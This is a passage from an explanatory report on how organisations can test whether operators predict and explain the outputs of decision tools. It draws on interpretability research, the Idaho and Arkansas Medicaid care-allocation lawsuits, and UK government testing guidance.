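# Testing whether operators can predict and explain the outputs of AI decision tools

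## What it means to predict and explain a tool's decisions

Government agencies, hospitals and insurers use decision tools to help decide who receives a benefit, what illness a patient has, or how many hours of care a disabled person gets. A *decision tool* is software that takes in facts about a case and returns a score, flag, diagnosis or recommendation to a person, who then makes or approves the decision. Its *operators* are the people who use the output in their work, such as caseworkers and doctors. The *delivery team* is the people who build or buy the tool, configure it and launch it. A *domain expert* knows the subject of the decisions, such as benefit law or radiology, and may know nothing about machine learning, the technique of fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand.

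Before such a tool goes into use, an organisation can give its operators two kinds of test. A *prediction test* measures whether they can say what the tool will output on cases they have not seen it handle. An *explanation test* measures whether the reasons they give for an output match what caused it. Both tests compare the operators' answers with the tool's behaviour, whether or not the tool is right about the case. A caseworker who correctly predicts that the tool will flag an honest claimant passes the prediction test and has also found an error worth reporting.

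Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that many systems, such as postal code sorting and ad servers, need no explanation, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because long study and use have given people good reason to rely on the system. They argue that explanation is needed when designers cannot write down everything they want from a system. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes such a case in medicine. A model that predicted death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others, because the asthma patients in the data had received more aggressive treatment. The pattern was real, so using it would have improved the model's accuracy on the same data. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have cut back the treatment that was keeping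 those patients alive. A doctor who had tried to predict the model's output for an asthma patient would probably have guessed "high risk", and the mismatch would have exposed the problem.

### A tool small enough to work through by hand

Suppose a benefits office has a tool that picks out claims for manual review. A claim gets 3 points for a late return (the claimant sent a form back after the deadline), 2 for a recent change of address and 1 for self-employment. The tool flags every claim with 4 points or more. Three yes-or-no facts make eight possible claims:

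| Late return (3) | Change of address (2) | Self-employed (1) | Points | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | no flag |
| no | no | yes | 1 | no flag |
| no | yes | no | 2 | no flag |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | no flag |
| yes | no | no | 3 | no flag |
| yes | no | yes | 4 | flag |
| yes | yes | no | 5 | flag |
| yes | yes | yes | 6 | flag |

A new claim arrives from a self-employed person who returned the form late and has not moved. A caseworker who knows the points adds 3 for the late form and 1 for self-employment, gets 4, and predicts a flag. Predicting the output for a new input is called *forward simulation*. In *counterfactual simulation*, the caseworker already knows the output and predicts how it would change if the input changed in a stated way. For example, if the same person were not self-employed, the claim would have 3 points and would not be flagged.

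Doshi-Velez and Kim originally described counterfactual simulation as a task in which the participant names a change that would produce a desired output. In Hase and Bansal's version, from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the tester makes the change and the participant predicts the result, which is easier to run at scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the term as Hase and Bansal do. The original version is also harder to mark, because a question can have more than one right answer. If asked how the self-employed claimant could have avoided the flag, one caseworker might correctly answer "by returning the form on time" and another "by being in ordinary employment".

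*Simulatability* is the degree to which a person can predict a model's outputs. By Lipton's stricter standard, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters (here the points and the threshold) and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Researchers have measured simulatability quite directly for small formulas. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), people answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and further questions about how it behaves when one of its variables moves within an interval.

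Even in the benefits office, a caseworker can predict the tool's outputs without following its calculation. The table shows that the tool flags a claim if the return was late and at least one of the other two facts is present, and a caseworker who notices this will predict all eight claims correctly without knowing about the points. If the delivery team cut the change of address from 2 points to 1, no flag would change, so a prediction test on flags cannot distinguish the old tool from the new one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that some common ways of checking explanations assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they share a reasoning process. The two versions of the points tool are a small counterexample, at least if the details of the arithmetic count as part of that process.

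Explanations need a separate check, which for a tool like this one means rerunning it with facts removed. Suppose a claim has all three facts, for a total of 6 points, and a caseworker tells the claimant that self-employment caused the flag. Without self-employment, the claim still scores 5 points and is flagged, so the caseworker's reason was wrong for this claim, though self-employment did make the difference for the claimant who had not moved. Removing only the late return lowers the total to 3 and clears the flag, so the late return was necessary. Removing only the change of address leaves 4 points and a flag, which makes the address look irrelevant too, but removing both the address and self-employment leaves 3 points and no flag. Changing one fact at a time can't reveal that two facts can substitute for each other, so a careful tester also changes some of them in pairs.

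For models that process text, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar procedure called *erasure*. The tester deletes the words that an explanation marks as most relevant and checks whether the output changes, or deletes the least relevant words and expects no change. Any such test must be able to count against the explanation, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) emphasises. To take an example from that paper, an explanation method that gives the same result after someone randomises the model's weights has explained nothing about the model.

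### Understanding a tool and knowing its internals

*Technical interpretability* is the study of how a model computes its outputs, by reading its structure or applying analysis methods to it. It produces knowledge about the model and those methods. A score on a prediction or explanation test, by contrast, depends on both the tool and the particular people tested. With the same software, the score may be lower in another office or higher after a day's training.

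Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three kinds. The most demanding has real users perform the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. A less demanding kind uses lay people and simplified tasks. The simulation exercises belong here in their scheme, although an office could run them with its own caseworkers on its own claims. The least demanding kind involves no people and uses a formal property of the model, such as having few parameters, as a proxy for its being understandable. They accept such proxies mainly where earlier experiments with people have validated them. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) is more sceptical and regards evaluation without people as weak evidence of whether an explanation is intelligible and whether it is true to the model.

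An organisation can have complete technical knowledge of a tool but no practical understanding of it. Suppose the benefits office replaces its three facts with a statistical model that adds up 400 weighted ones. The engineer can print every weight, but a caseworker with five minutes per claim can't use the printout and will do no better on a prediction test with it. Lipton argued against calling certain types of model inherently interpretable, because a long enough weighted sum, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree (a branching series of questions) may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A person may also easily follow the one path that a claim takes through a tree without understanding the whole tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) therefore limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

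An engineer who reads even a single weight correctly may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In another of Lipton's examples, a model may associate vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also has data on old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

The reverse case is a caseworker who has never seen the points but has learned, from handling thousands of claims under the original points tool, that "late plus anything else" means a flag. This person would do very well on a prediction test until something changed. If the delivery team raises the threshold from 4 to 5, a late, self-employed claimant who has not moved no longer gets a flag. The engineer knows this at once, while the caseworker finds out after a few wrong predictions. Knowledge from experience is real, but it can go out of date, and it covers only the sorts of claim the caseworker has met.

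People can give useful reasons for a decision without knowing the mechanism behind it. Lipton observed that people explain their own decisions all the time, and that these explanations are unlikely to reveal how their brains work.

### Kinds of explanation

Operators rarely have to invent explanations from nothing. Many tools come with some, in a handful of forms.

A *feature attribution* gives each input factor a share of the credit for an output. For the claim with all three facts, the obvious attribution follows the points: half to the late return, a third to the change of address, and a sixth to self-employment. SHAP, a widely used method, instead considers every order in which the factors could be added and averages the change each factor makes when it is added. When SHAP is applied to the flag, the late return tips the claim over the threshold in four of the six possible orders, and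 each of the other two facts does so in one, so the shares are two thirds, a sixth and a sixth. The first set of shares divides up the score and the second divides up the flag, so both are correct. But an operator who sees the first set and concludes that the change of address contributes more to a flag than self-employment does has misread it. LIME, another common method, gets its shares by fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs on slight variations of the case.

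A *counterfactual explanation* names a change that would have altered the output, as in "there would have been no flag if the form had come back on time." An *example-based explanation* points to similar cases, as when a diagnostic tool shows a doctor earlier scans that resemble the patient's. *Written reasons* explain the output in ordinary sentences, which makes them the easiest kind to read, though perhaps also the easiest to get wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component, trained on human-written explanations, writes the explanation. That training makes the text sound right but doesn't guarantee that it describes what the model did.

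In their specification on explainability, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) define two terms that are useful for describing this risk. A *rationale* is the information, or the analysis of it, on which a system based a decision, and a *justification* is information sufficient to choose the decision, whether or not the system used it. "This claimant was overpaid last year" might be a good justification for reviewing a claim, but it cannot be the rationale for a flag from the points tool, which has no data on overpayments.

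Explanations also differ in scope. A *global* explanation, such as the list of points with its threshold, describes how the model behaves overall. A *local* one, such as "late return and self-employed", describes a single output. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that global knowledge matters more to someone looking for bias and local knowledge to someone who must justify a particular decision. Local explanations are therefore the most immediately useful to a caseworker, but even a large number of them may not show how the model behaves overall. Someone could read a hundred explanations of flagged claims with a late return and a change of address and still not know how the tool treats a late return combined with self-employment.

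The most important distinction for an explanation test is between *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, and *plausibility*, how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual basis for the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot measure faithfulness by judging explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not have needed the explanation. If they are right, domain experts cannot grade an explanation test by how sensible the answers sound, and the answer key has to come from the tool.

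That key is easy to produce for a tool with eight possible inputs, but not for a large model. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation method would ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so must be wrong somewhere. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary by task and by region of the input. Six years later, there is still no agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a field that relies on indirect measures, each with its own assumptions, whose results can differ from one task or model to the next. A tester who writes "faithful" on a score sheet should therefore also record how the answer key was produced.

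People disagree about how much faithfulness an explanation should give up to be more useful. ISO/IEC allow explanations for people affected by a decision to focus on the factors those people can control, and to put comprehension ahead of fidelity to the system's inner workings. That seems reasonable for a loan applicant who wants to know what to do next, but it is more dangerous for an operator, who needs to know when the tool has gone wrong.

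### The same words in official documents

Official guidance gives the same words different meanings than this research does. *Developing and using a model that serves the public good*, from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, clearly distinguishes explainable models from interpretable ones. A model is explainable if one can work through it at every stage and understand how it came to its output, and interpretable if there is assurance that it does what its owners think it does.

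The regulator illustrates this with two hypothetical models. The first rates the energy efficiency of homes to give advice, and the households do not mind how it works. Its makers choose a machine learning model and test it by changing the inputs many times and checking that the outputs are as expected. For example, a brand new home should not get a low rating. This is interpretability in the regulator's sense, and it is fairly close to a prediction test taken by the modellers themselves. The second model uses personal health data to produce a rating that affects access to some health services. The public asks many questions about it, so it has to be fully explainable to all audiences as well as quality-assured.

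ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and related technology, prefers the word *explicability*. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025) uses it interchangeably with *explainability*, which ETSI notes is not a commonly accepted word in UK English. ETSI informally describes explicability as "show your working", the instruction familiar from school mathematics. However, the document's list of terms defines the two words differently. Explicability is the property of an action that someone can account for or understand, while explainability is an AI system's property of expressing the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. The definition of explainability comes from ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI.

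The newer ISO/IEC specification shifts the emphasis to the audience. It defines explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, and it warns that explanations made for developers can be incomprehensible to end users. By this definition, a tool could be explainable to its delivery team but not to the caseworkers who use it, and a test with operators would detect that difference. The specification also notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses *explainability* to cover what some call interpretability. Jacovi and Goldberg use the two words interchangeably, while a UK cross-government testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, contrasts explaining how a clinical system reaches decisions with interpreting what it might be doing.

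*Prediction* also has more than one meaning. The ISO/IEC (2022) vocabulary standard uses the word for the primary output of an AI system, and lists AI explainability and AI predictability under separate headings. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses predictability to mean the extent to which people can anticipate indicators such as performance and safety. A manager may predict quite reliably in this sense that a tool will be wrong on about one claim in twenty, without knowing which claims it will flag.

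The sections that follow use "output" for what a tool produces and "prediction" for what a person expects it to produce. *Explainability* and *explicability* both mean that someone can give the reasons for an output in terms people understand. *Technical interpretability* means work on a model's internals, and "interpretability" appears alone only where a source uses it that way.

### Prediction, explanation, trust and better decisions

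Discussions of whether people "understand" a decision tool often conflate four questions: whether they can predict its outputs, whether they can explain them, whether they trust the tool, and whether they make better decisions with it. The answers can differ for the same people and the same tool.

The experienced caseworker shows that someone may predict a tool's decisions well but explain them badly, for example by believing that the tool gives equal points for a change of address and for self-employment. Someone can also explain one decision correctly but be unable to predict another. A domain expert sees a flagged claim with a late return and a change of address and correctly says that both were needed. The same expert may have no idea what the tool will do with a claim that has a late return and self-employment, because one correct local explanation does not reveal the threshold.

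Trust is harder to define. Lipton pointed out that if it means confidence that a tool is usually right, accuracy figures can provide it and explanations add nothing. Trust may also mean feeling at ease with a familiar system, or being willing to hand over control. When people hand over control, it matters which cases the tool gets wrong as well as how many. Relying on a tool that fails only where people also fail adds little risk, but one that fails on cases people find easy needs supervision. None of these attitudes is evidence that a person understands the tool. Liking an explanation is also poor evidence, since Hase and Bansal found no sign that participants' ratings of explanations predicted how much the explanations helped them. Misplaced trust leads to *over-reliance*, which is following the tool when it is wrong.

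An agency or a hospital ultimately wants better decisions, but people can make them without understanding the tool any better. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its output. These explanations are all false, because the system highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they follow the tool more often when it is right and score better.

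Operators can also understand a tool without making better decisions. A caseworker who predicts every flag perfectly may know no more than before about whether a claim contains an error. To find out whether the tool helps, the office has to measure how often the caseworkers alone, the tool alone, and the two together reach the correct answer. Suppose the caseworkers alone judge 80 claims in 100 correctly, the tool alone 85, and the caseworkers with the tool 83. The tool has improved the caseworkers' decisions, but there is no *human–AI synergy*, which would require the pair to do better than whichever of them does better alone. The office would have got more claims right by following the tool every time.

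## Care allocations in Idaho and Arkansas that officials could not explain

Idaho has used a real tool much like the benefits office's points tool. It adds and subtracts dollar amounts to set a yearly care budget for each disabled adult in a state programme. When many of those budgets fell in 2011, the programme's officials could not explain why particular people had lost so much. In 2016, Arkansas had a similar problem with a formula that set hours of home care. Both programmes are part of Medicaid, the health insurance for Americans on low incomes, which the federal government and the states fund jointly. They serve people who might otherwise have to live in an institution, so a large cut can determine whether someone can keep living at home.

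### Idaho's budget spreadsheet

Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho described how the tool worked in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the main ruling on it. Once a year an assessor working for a contractor visited each of the roughly 3,600 participants, looked at their medical records and filled in a form of about six pages. For toileting, the assessor chose between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support", and the software assigned a dollar amount to the choice. For one plaintiff, K.C., the software started with a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. It then adjusted the resulting $30,167.94 in the same way for the other answers on the form. The final total was the most her services could cost that year, and a care manager at the state's Department of Health and Welfare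 checked her plan of services against it. Neither the assessors nor the care managers set the dollar amounts assigned to the answers.

Idaho had sensible reasons for wanting such a tool. Care at home can be both cheaper and better than care in an institution, and the state's rules called for an individual budget based on each person's measured abilities, behaviour and medical needs. In July 2011 the department revised the formula, saying it wanted to account for people's living situation. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (Smith and Clifton, 2015), an earlier appeal ruling in the same case, reports that the department altered the weights, stopped counting "needing assistance with mobility", and lowered the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. The new formula also had a separate line for living situation, which gave K.C. almost $9,000 back, so the lower constant did not mean that everyone lost $30,000.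 To find out how the revision changed one person's budget, somebody had to run that person's answers through both versions.

The department's letter told recipients their budget but not how it was calculated. It referred to the needs form and a review of the case file, then stated "your individual budget is calculated to be", followed by an amount. *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023), given to a US Senate committee by the recipients' lawyer, describes a client whose budget fell from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's own assessor had noted that the client would lose skills and independence if his services were reduced. Eppink wrote to ask how the department turned assessments into budgets, and its attorneys replied that the system was a "trade secret". He and his clients sued in January 2012, and within weeks they obtained the system through a court order and found that it was a fairly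 basic Excel spreadsheet with the formulas in hidden cells.

Eppink's team then took sworn testimony from the employee who had devised the formulas, the head of the disabilities bureau, the assessment supervisor and others. They agreed that the budgets had dropped after the department re-ran its statistical model. None could explain why the new version cut some people's budgets so severely, and each named a colleague who might know, until the referrals led back to someone already named. This account comes from the opposing lawyer, and Winmill did not rule on how well officials understood the tool. But he found from their testimony that the department had never checked how many people received too little, or whether the tool was cutting budgets arbitrarily.

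### The data behind the budgets

The recipients' side spent over $40,000 on three experts, who found serious problems with the data as well as the model. A department analyst had fitted the formula to past cases, using assessment results and earlier spending to predict future spending. As the district court recounted, the department started with 3,512 records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them, and nobody found out at the time why it had rejected the rest. The formula therefore rested on about a fifth of the original records. (The court's own figure, that 66% went unused, fits only if one leaves out the first 1,300.)

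The department replied that 733 records were enough for statistical purposes. Even if they were, the sample could still be skewed. The department's own analyst found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, probably because record-keeping there was switching to a new system. Winmill also thought that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

Staff estimated that the tool gave an inadequate budget to 10% to 15% of participants, or several hundred people. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but the judge replied that hundreds of budgets could be unsatisfactory even if the average was satisfactory. He also noted that in an earlier period, when staff could reconsider budgets by hand, they raised 62% of the ones they reconsidered. People who thought their budgets were too low were presumably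 the most likely to ask, so this is not an error rate for the whole programme, but it does suggest that the people checking the tool often disagreed with it.

### What counted as a reason in court

The legal argument was based on due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. Smith and Clifton held that the agency had to give its reason in enough detail for the recipient to prepare a defence, but the 2011 letters contained no reason for the cuts.

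In 2012 the department proposed an improved letter with the full budget calculation and the needs form attached, so that recipients could follow the arithmetic line by line. The court rejected it because one year's arithmetic does not show why the total differs from last year's. Another version failed in 2014. ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* quotes Winmill's objection that recipients learned only that "several factors may have affected" their budgets, and not which ones. The department was offering a global explanation of what can affect budgets, but the law required a local explanation of why each recipient's budget had changed.

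A third proposal had boxes for the assessor to tick, such as one for a change in the person's answers since the previous year. The court rejected this too in 2016, because an assessor could tick a box saying she had "verified" a change without explaining how. The form also had a space for other reasons, and the department gave six examples of when assessors would use it, such as when more than one person had supplied the information. None of the examples was a change in the formula, even though the formula had changed in 2011.

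Besides ruling on the letters in 2016, Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, and he ordered the department to produce a plan to improve it and test it regularly. A manager testified that the department had always meant to test the tool but had stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began.

### Arkansas's hours of care

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide at their own discretion how many hours of help a disabled person needed with tasks such as dressing and bathing. In January 2016, the state switched to an algorithmic method called Resource Utilization Groups, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). Staff filled in a standard assessment, an algorithm used the answers to sort each person into a tier, and the tier determined the hours. An assessor who thought the hours were too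 low could no longer simply award more.

The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains in *Court Ordered Information* that federal officials approved its newly merged care programme on the understanding that it would allocate hours with an objective tool. A federal official later confirmed this in an email quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, saying the federal agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". The concern about discretion was reasonable, since two nurses may well give different hours to people with the same needs.

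The recipients' lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, said most people went from about eight hours of care a day to about five, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. The plaintiffs in the leading state case alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's summary of the state Supreme Court's ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) describes one absurd result, in which an amputee lost hours because the assessment recorded no "foot problems".

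The Arkansas courts ruled mainly on what the department had told people, so there is less evidence than in Idaho about what its staff understood. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, decided in November 2016, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled that the department had not given Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old recipient, adequate notice. The court rejected her other claim, that the department had no ascertainable standards for setting hours. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a formula is a definite standard even when nobody explains it.

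Seven other recipients, including Ledgerwood, sued in state court in January 2017 over how the department had adopted the formula. The judge temporarily stopped the department from cutting their hours, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that order. In May 2018 the judge ruled that the public notice of the new rule had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change, and barred the department from using the formula until it adopted the rule properly. The department brought in an emergency rule within days. This led to a dispute over contempt of court, which the department eventually won.

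Arkansas replaced the formula in 2019, but disputes over notices and appeals continued. According to the recipients' lawyers in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the new system was less complex but found 30% of people on the programme ineligible for any care. Jacquelyn Dearmore, who has leukaemia, sued after her weekly hours fell from 33 to 24 following a new type of assessment. Her lawsuit alleged that the department was still not giving adequate notice, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *2nd suit filed over in home care cuts*. Three other recipients sued because the department had cut their care before hearing their appeals, and a federal appeals court sided with them in 2022, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit* (2022).

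### Which faults a test would have caught

Suppose each state had run three tests before launch. In the first, assessors try to predict the allocations of clients they know. In the second, they try to explain why a client's allocation differs from last year's. In the third, an analyst does an ordinary check of the data and code. Nobody ran these tests, so the entries below are judgements, and some are open to argument.

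| Fault | Predicting for known clients | Explaining a change between years | Checking data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho: revised formula cuts some budgets by a third | yes | yes | yes, by running both versions on the same people |
| Idaho: help with mobility no longer counts | only with suitable clients | yes | yes |
| Idaho: wrong or missing records | no | no | yes |
| Idaho: one region underrepresented | unlikely | no | yes |
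| Idaho: budgets too low for 10–15% of people | not reliably | no | only with a separate measure of need |
| Arkansas: amputee without "foot problems" | yes, with an amputee among the clients | yes | perhaps not |

A prediction test would have been good at exposing sudden cuts. An assessor who knew the man with the $52,000 budget and his continuing need for services would probably have predicted a figure close to that. When the formula produced $34,000 instead, somebody would have checked it. But a year later, the same assessor would have seen dozens of the new budgets and learned to expect low ones. The predictions would then have been accurate, and the test would not have flagged the budgets even though they were no more adequate than before.

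A prediction test would have missed the faults in Idaho's data for a similar reason. Someone can learn exactly what a formula does without knowing that its weights came from a fifth of the records, or that those records included hardly any from one region. To find these faults, someone has to count the discarded records and compare the sample with the caseload.

To catch inadequate budgets, the tester also has to ask what each person needs, separately from what the tool will give. Idaho later had this kind of evidence about a proposed replacement before using it. Eppink reports that in one group of recipients, the new budgets would have met the needs of 23% only "somewhat" and of another 23% "not at all".

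A change in someone's allocation between two years is hard to explain because the person's answers and the formula may both have changed. Running last year's answers through this year's formula separates the two effects. For example, if someone was allocated $50,000 last year, and the new formula gives $38,000 on the same answers and $36,000 on this year's answers, then $12,000 of the cut comes from the formula and $2,000 from the changed answers. An assessor who tells this person "your needs have gone down" has explained only a seventh of the cut. The split can differ if the tester changes the answers before the formula, so the tester should settle the order in advance.

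The same exercise would have revealed that Idaho's budget calculation left out mobility. The form still included a mobility question, so an assessor might easily have attributed a lower budget to an improvement in someone's walking. Changing only that answer and recalculating would have shown whether it affected the budget.

In the Arkansas amputee's case, the software may have worked as its designers intended, and a programmer checking the code against its specification might have found nothing wrong. A nurse would have seen the problem at once if the test cases had included an amputee.

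Idaho also had a problem outside the software. Assessors copied scores by hand from 13 pages of a booklet onto a worksheet and added them up, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. A prediction test would miss a copying or addition error if the assessor predicted the budget from the same wrong total. Having a second assessor score the same person independently would be a better check.

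### Why simple arithmetic went unexplained

Idaho's formula was about as transparent as a model can be by Lipton's standard of simulatability, because an assessor with the list of weights and a calculator could have reproduced any budget. But the department kept the formulas in hidden cells and treated them as secret, and Eppink describes its internal documentation as too cursory to explain the system. The training the department described to the court in 2016 covered when assessors should tick a box and write an explanation, which would not have helped an assessor who didn't know what the revision had done.

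Part of the difficulty was mathematical. In a statistical model of this kind, adding a new factor such as living situation can change the weights of all the others, and explaining those changes takes some statistical training. The department's analyst needed to be able to explain them, but an assessor only had to say which lines had lowered a client's budget and whether the client or the formula had changed. Comparing two spreadsheets would have been enough to do that.

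Idaho's attempt to replace the tool also failed because of secrecy. In a settlement the court approved in January 2017, the department agreed to build a new tool. It chose a commercial assessment after a working group that included the recipients' lawyers had compared three. Apparently nobody asked whether recipients could read the manual. When their lawyers requested it in 2021, the publisher refused, although it sells it on its website for $130. The court ruled that recipients must have access to the manual in some circumstances, the publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again.

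Winmill held the department in contempt for missing its deadline, but called the question close and acknowledged its serious efforts to comply (*K.W. v. Armstrong*, US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025). The state was still choosing an assessment in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). Until a new model is ready, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare promises in *About the KW Lawsuit* to keep each person's budget at its highest level since the July 2011 revision, which nobody could explain.

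## How UK public bodies are told to test explanations

A British department planning to launch a tool like Idaho's today would have plenty of official guidance on checking its explanations first. The broadest is *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for the whole public sector. Mibin Boban, who chairs the government's community of software testers, wrote it, and the reviewers included testers from the Home Office, the Department for Work and Pensions and NHS England. The community held a workshop in March 2025, released a beta version in June and announced the framework more widely in September in a Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) blog post, *How do we test and assure AI in Government* (2025).

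### Three checks and a recommendation

Under one of the framework's 11 principles, "Test What You Can Explain or Interpret", testers should find out whether an output makes sense as well as whether it is correct, because nobody can trust or fix a decision that they can't explain or interpret.

The framework suggests three ways to check explainability: attribution tools such as SHAP and LIME, review by domain experts, and comprehension checks with users. In the benefits office, an analyst might run SHAP on a flagged claim and get a chart attributing the flag mostly to the late return. A benefits expert would then consider whether a late return is a good reason to review a claim. Finally, caseworkers would read the explanation and answer questions about it.

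These checks detect different faults. The expert might object to self-employment as a factor, even though the chart correctly shows that the tool uses it. The comprehension check might show that caseworkers read the chart as a list of things the claimant did wrong. Neither check shows whether the late return caused the flag. Only the attribution method draws on the tool's behaviour, and even data scientists can misread its charts.

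The checks come at several points in a project. While building the model, data scientists initially analyse which factors matter. In the framework's example, one factor accounts for 40% of the importance in a decision tree model, and domain experts say whether that seems right. Before launch, testers examine whether the explanations are "accurate, complete, and useful", and a pilot group tries the tool. The testers usually end their report by recommending that the project proceed, proceed with conditions, or rework something. Senior managers or a governance board then decide.

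The framework leaves departments to choose the score that separates a "go" from a "no-go". Its sample results for accuracy and speed come with targets, such as 92% accuracy against a target of 90%. The sample result for explanations, that users found them confusing in 3 cases out of 10, has no target. It also counts only complaints, so in the other seven cases users may have understood the explanation or misunderstood it without noticing.

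Departments should also be able to measure how often staff override the tool, since a high rate may mean that they distrust it or that it performs badly. A low rate does not show that the tool works well, because staff also rarely override a tool they have stopped checking.

### Changing the inputs of an energy model

In the Office for Statistics Regulation's example of an imaginary energy-rating model, the modellers change the inputs and check whether the output changes as expected, which comes closer to a test with right and wrong answers. Suppose the model scores homes from 0 to 100, and a 1930s house with single glazing scores 48. The modellers change only the glazing in its record, from single to double, and expect the score to rise. A new score of 53 matches their expectation, while 45 means that something is wrong with either the model or their understanding of it. They repeat this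 for hundreds of homes and many kinds of change, including some that should make no difference, such as a new house number. They then report the share of results that matched. The testing framework has a similar check for medical images, in which a 5% change in brightness should not radically alter the output.

The modellers have to write down what they expect before they run the test, because afterwards it is too easy to think of a reason why double glazing might lower a score. They also have to keep the altered homes realistic. If they change the year of construction to 2025 but leave the solid walls and the coal fire, the model's score may not matter, because few real homes are like that.

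In the regulator's example, the people building the model run the test without the advisers who will discuss the ratings with households. Those advisers need to understand the model, and they could easily take a counterfactual simulation test. They would see the house that scored 48 and say whether double glazing would raise the score, and perhaps by roughly how much.

The regulator also recommends taking a varied set of individual outputs and manually checking how the model reached each one. This suits a points system or a short decision tree. When a model is too complex for anyone to follow, the modellers depend much more on changing the inputs. In that case, the regulator wants them to be sure that a simpler model would not have done the job. It also accepts that no team can test every outcome. For a model that scores children's reading age and so affects which class they join, it suggests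 a trial phase in which people can challenge the results.

### The Ministry of Justice's eight questions

The Ministry of Justice's ethics process covers explanations in a questionnaire, which appears in The Alan Turing Institute's *Development Phase Activity Booklet (text only)* (2025). While developing a model, the project team answers yes or no to each question and adds a justification or evidence.

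Eight of the questions concern explainability. Five are mainly about the model. They ask whether the team can explain how it collected or calculated each input, whether it can give clear global and local explanations, whether the model is still as explainable after the data has grown, whether the team has recorded why a simpler model would not do, and whether the explanation is reproducible. The other three are about people: whether the team has considered everyone who might need an explanation, whether users know enough to understand it, and whether each group finds it accessible and easy.

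Reproducibility is the easiest of these to check, since an analyst can generate an explanation twice and compare the results. But it guarantees very little. If the benefits office had software that attributed every flag to self-employment, its explanations would be perfectly reproducible but right for at most one of the three kinds of claim that the tool flags.

The question about whether users know enough is the closest to an explanation test, but the value of the answer depends on the team's evidence. The booklet's examples of evidence are workshop insights, project documents and stakeholder feedback. One team might write "yes, all caseworkers attended a briefing", and another "yes, 18 of 20 caseworkers correctly identified which fact had caused a flag". Both teams have completed the form, but only the second has tested whether its caseworkers can explain a flag.

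The questionnaire is stricter about accuracy than about explanations. It includes questions on whether performance is within acceptable thresholds and whether the team has signed off the error rates with the right people, but none on how often explanations are wrong or people misunderstand them. It also includes a question on whether the model's outputs are "consistent and aligned to expectations", which could lead to a prediction test if someone on the team asked whose expectations these were.

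### OncoFlow and the AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, has discussed explanations for a real product. Its AI Airlock programme works with companies to find out how the rules should treat their AI tools. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes an online workshop on 18 March 2025, where people from the NHS, industry, universities and government used OncoFlow, a cancer-treatment tool, as a case study.

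OncoFlow supports the meetings at which specialists agree on a patient's treatment. It has two models. The first reads the patient's medical reports and extracts facts, such as tumour size and whether the cancer has spread. The second compares those facts with treatment guidelines and suggests treatments. The specialists get these suggestions along with a structured summary of the patient.

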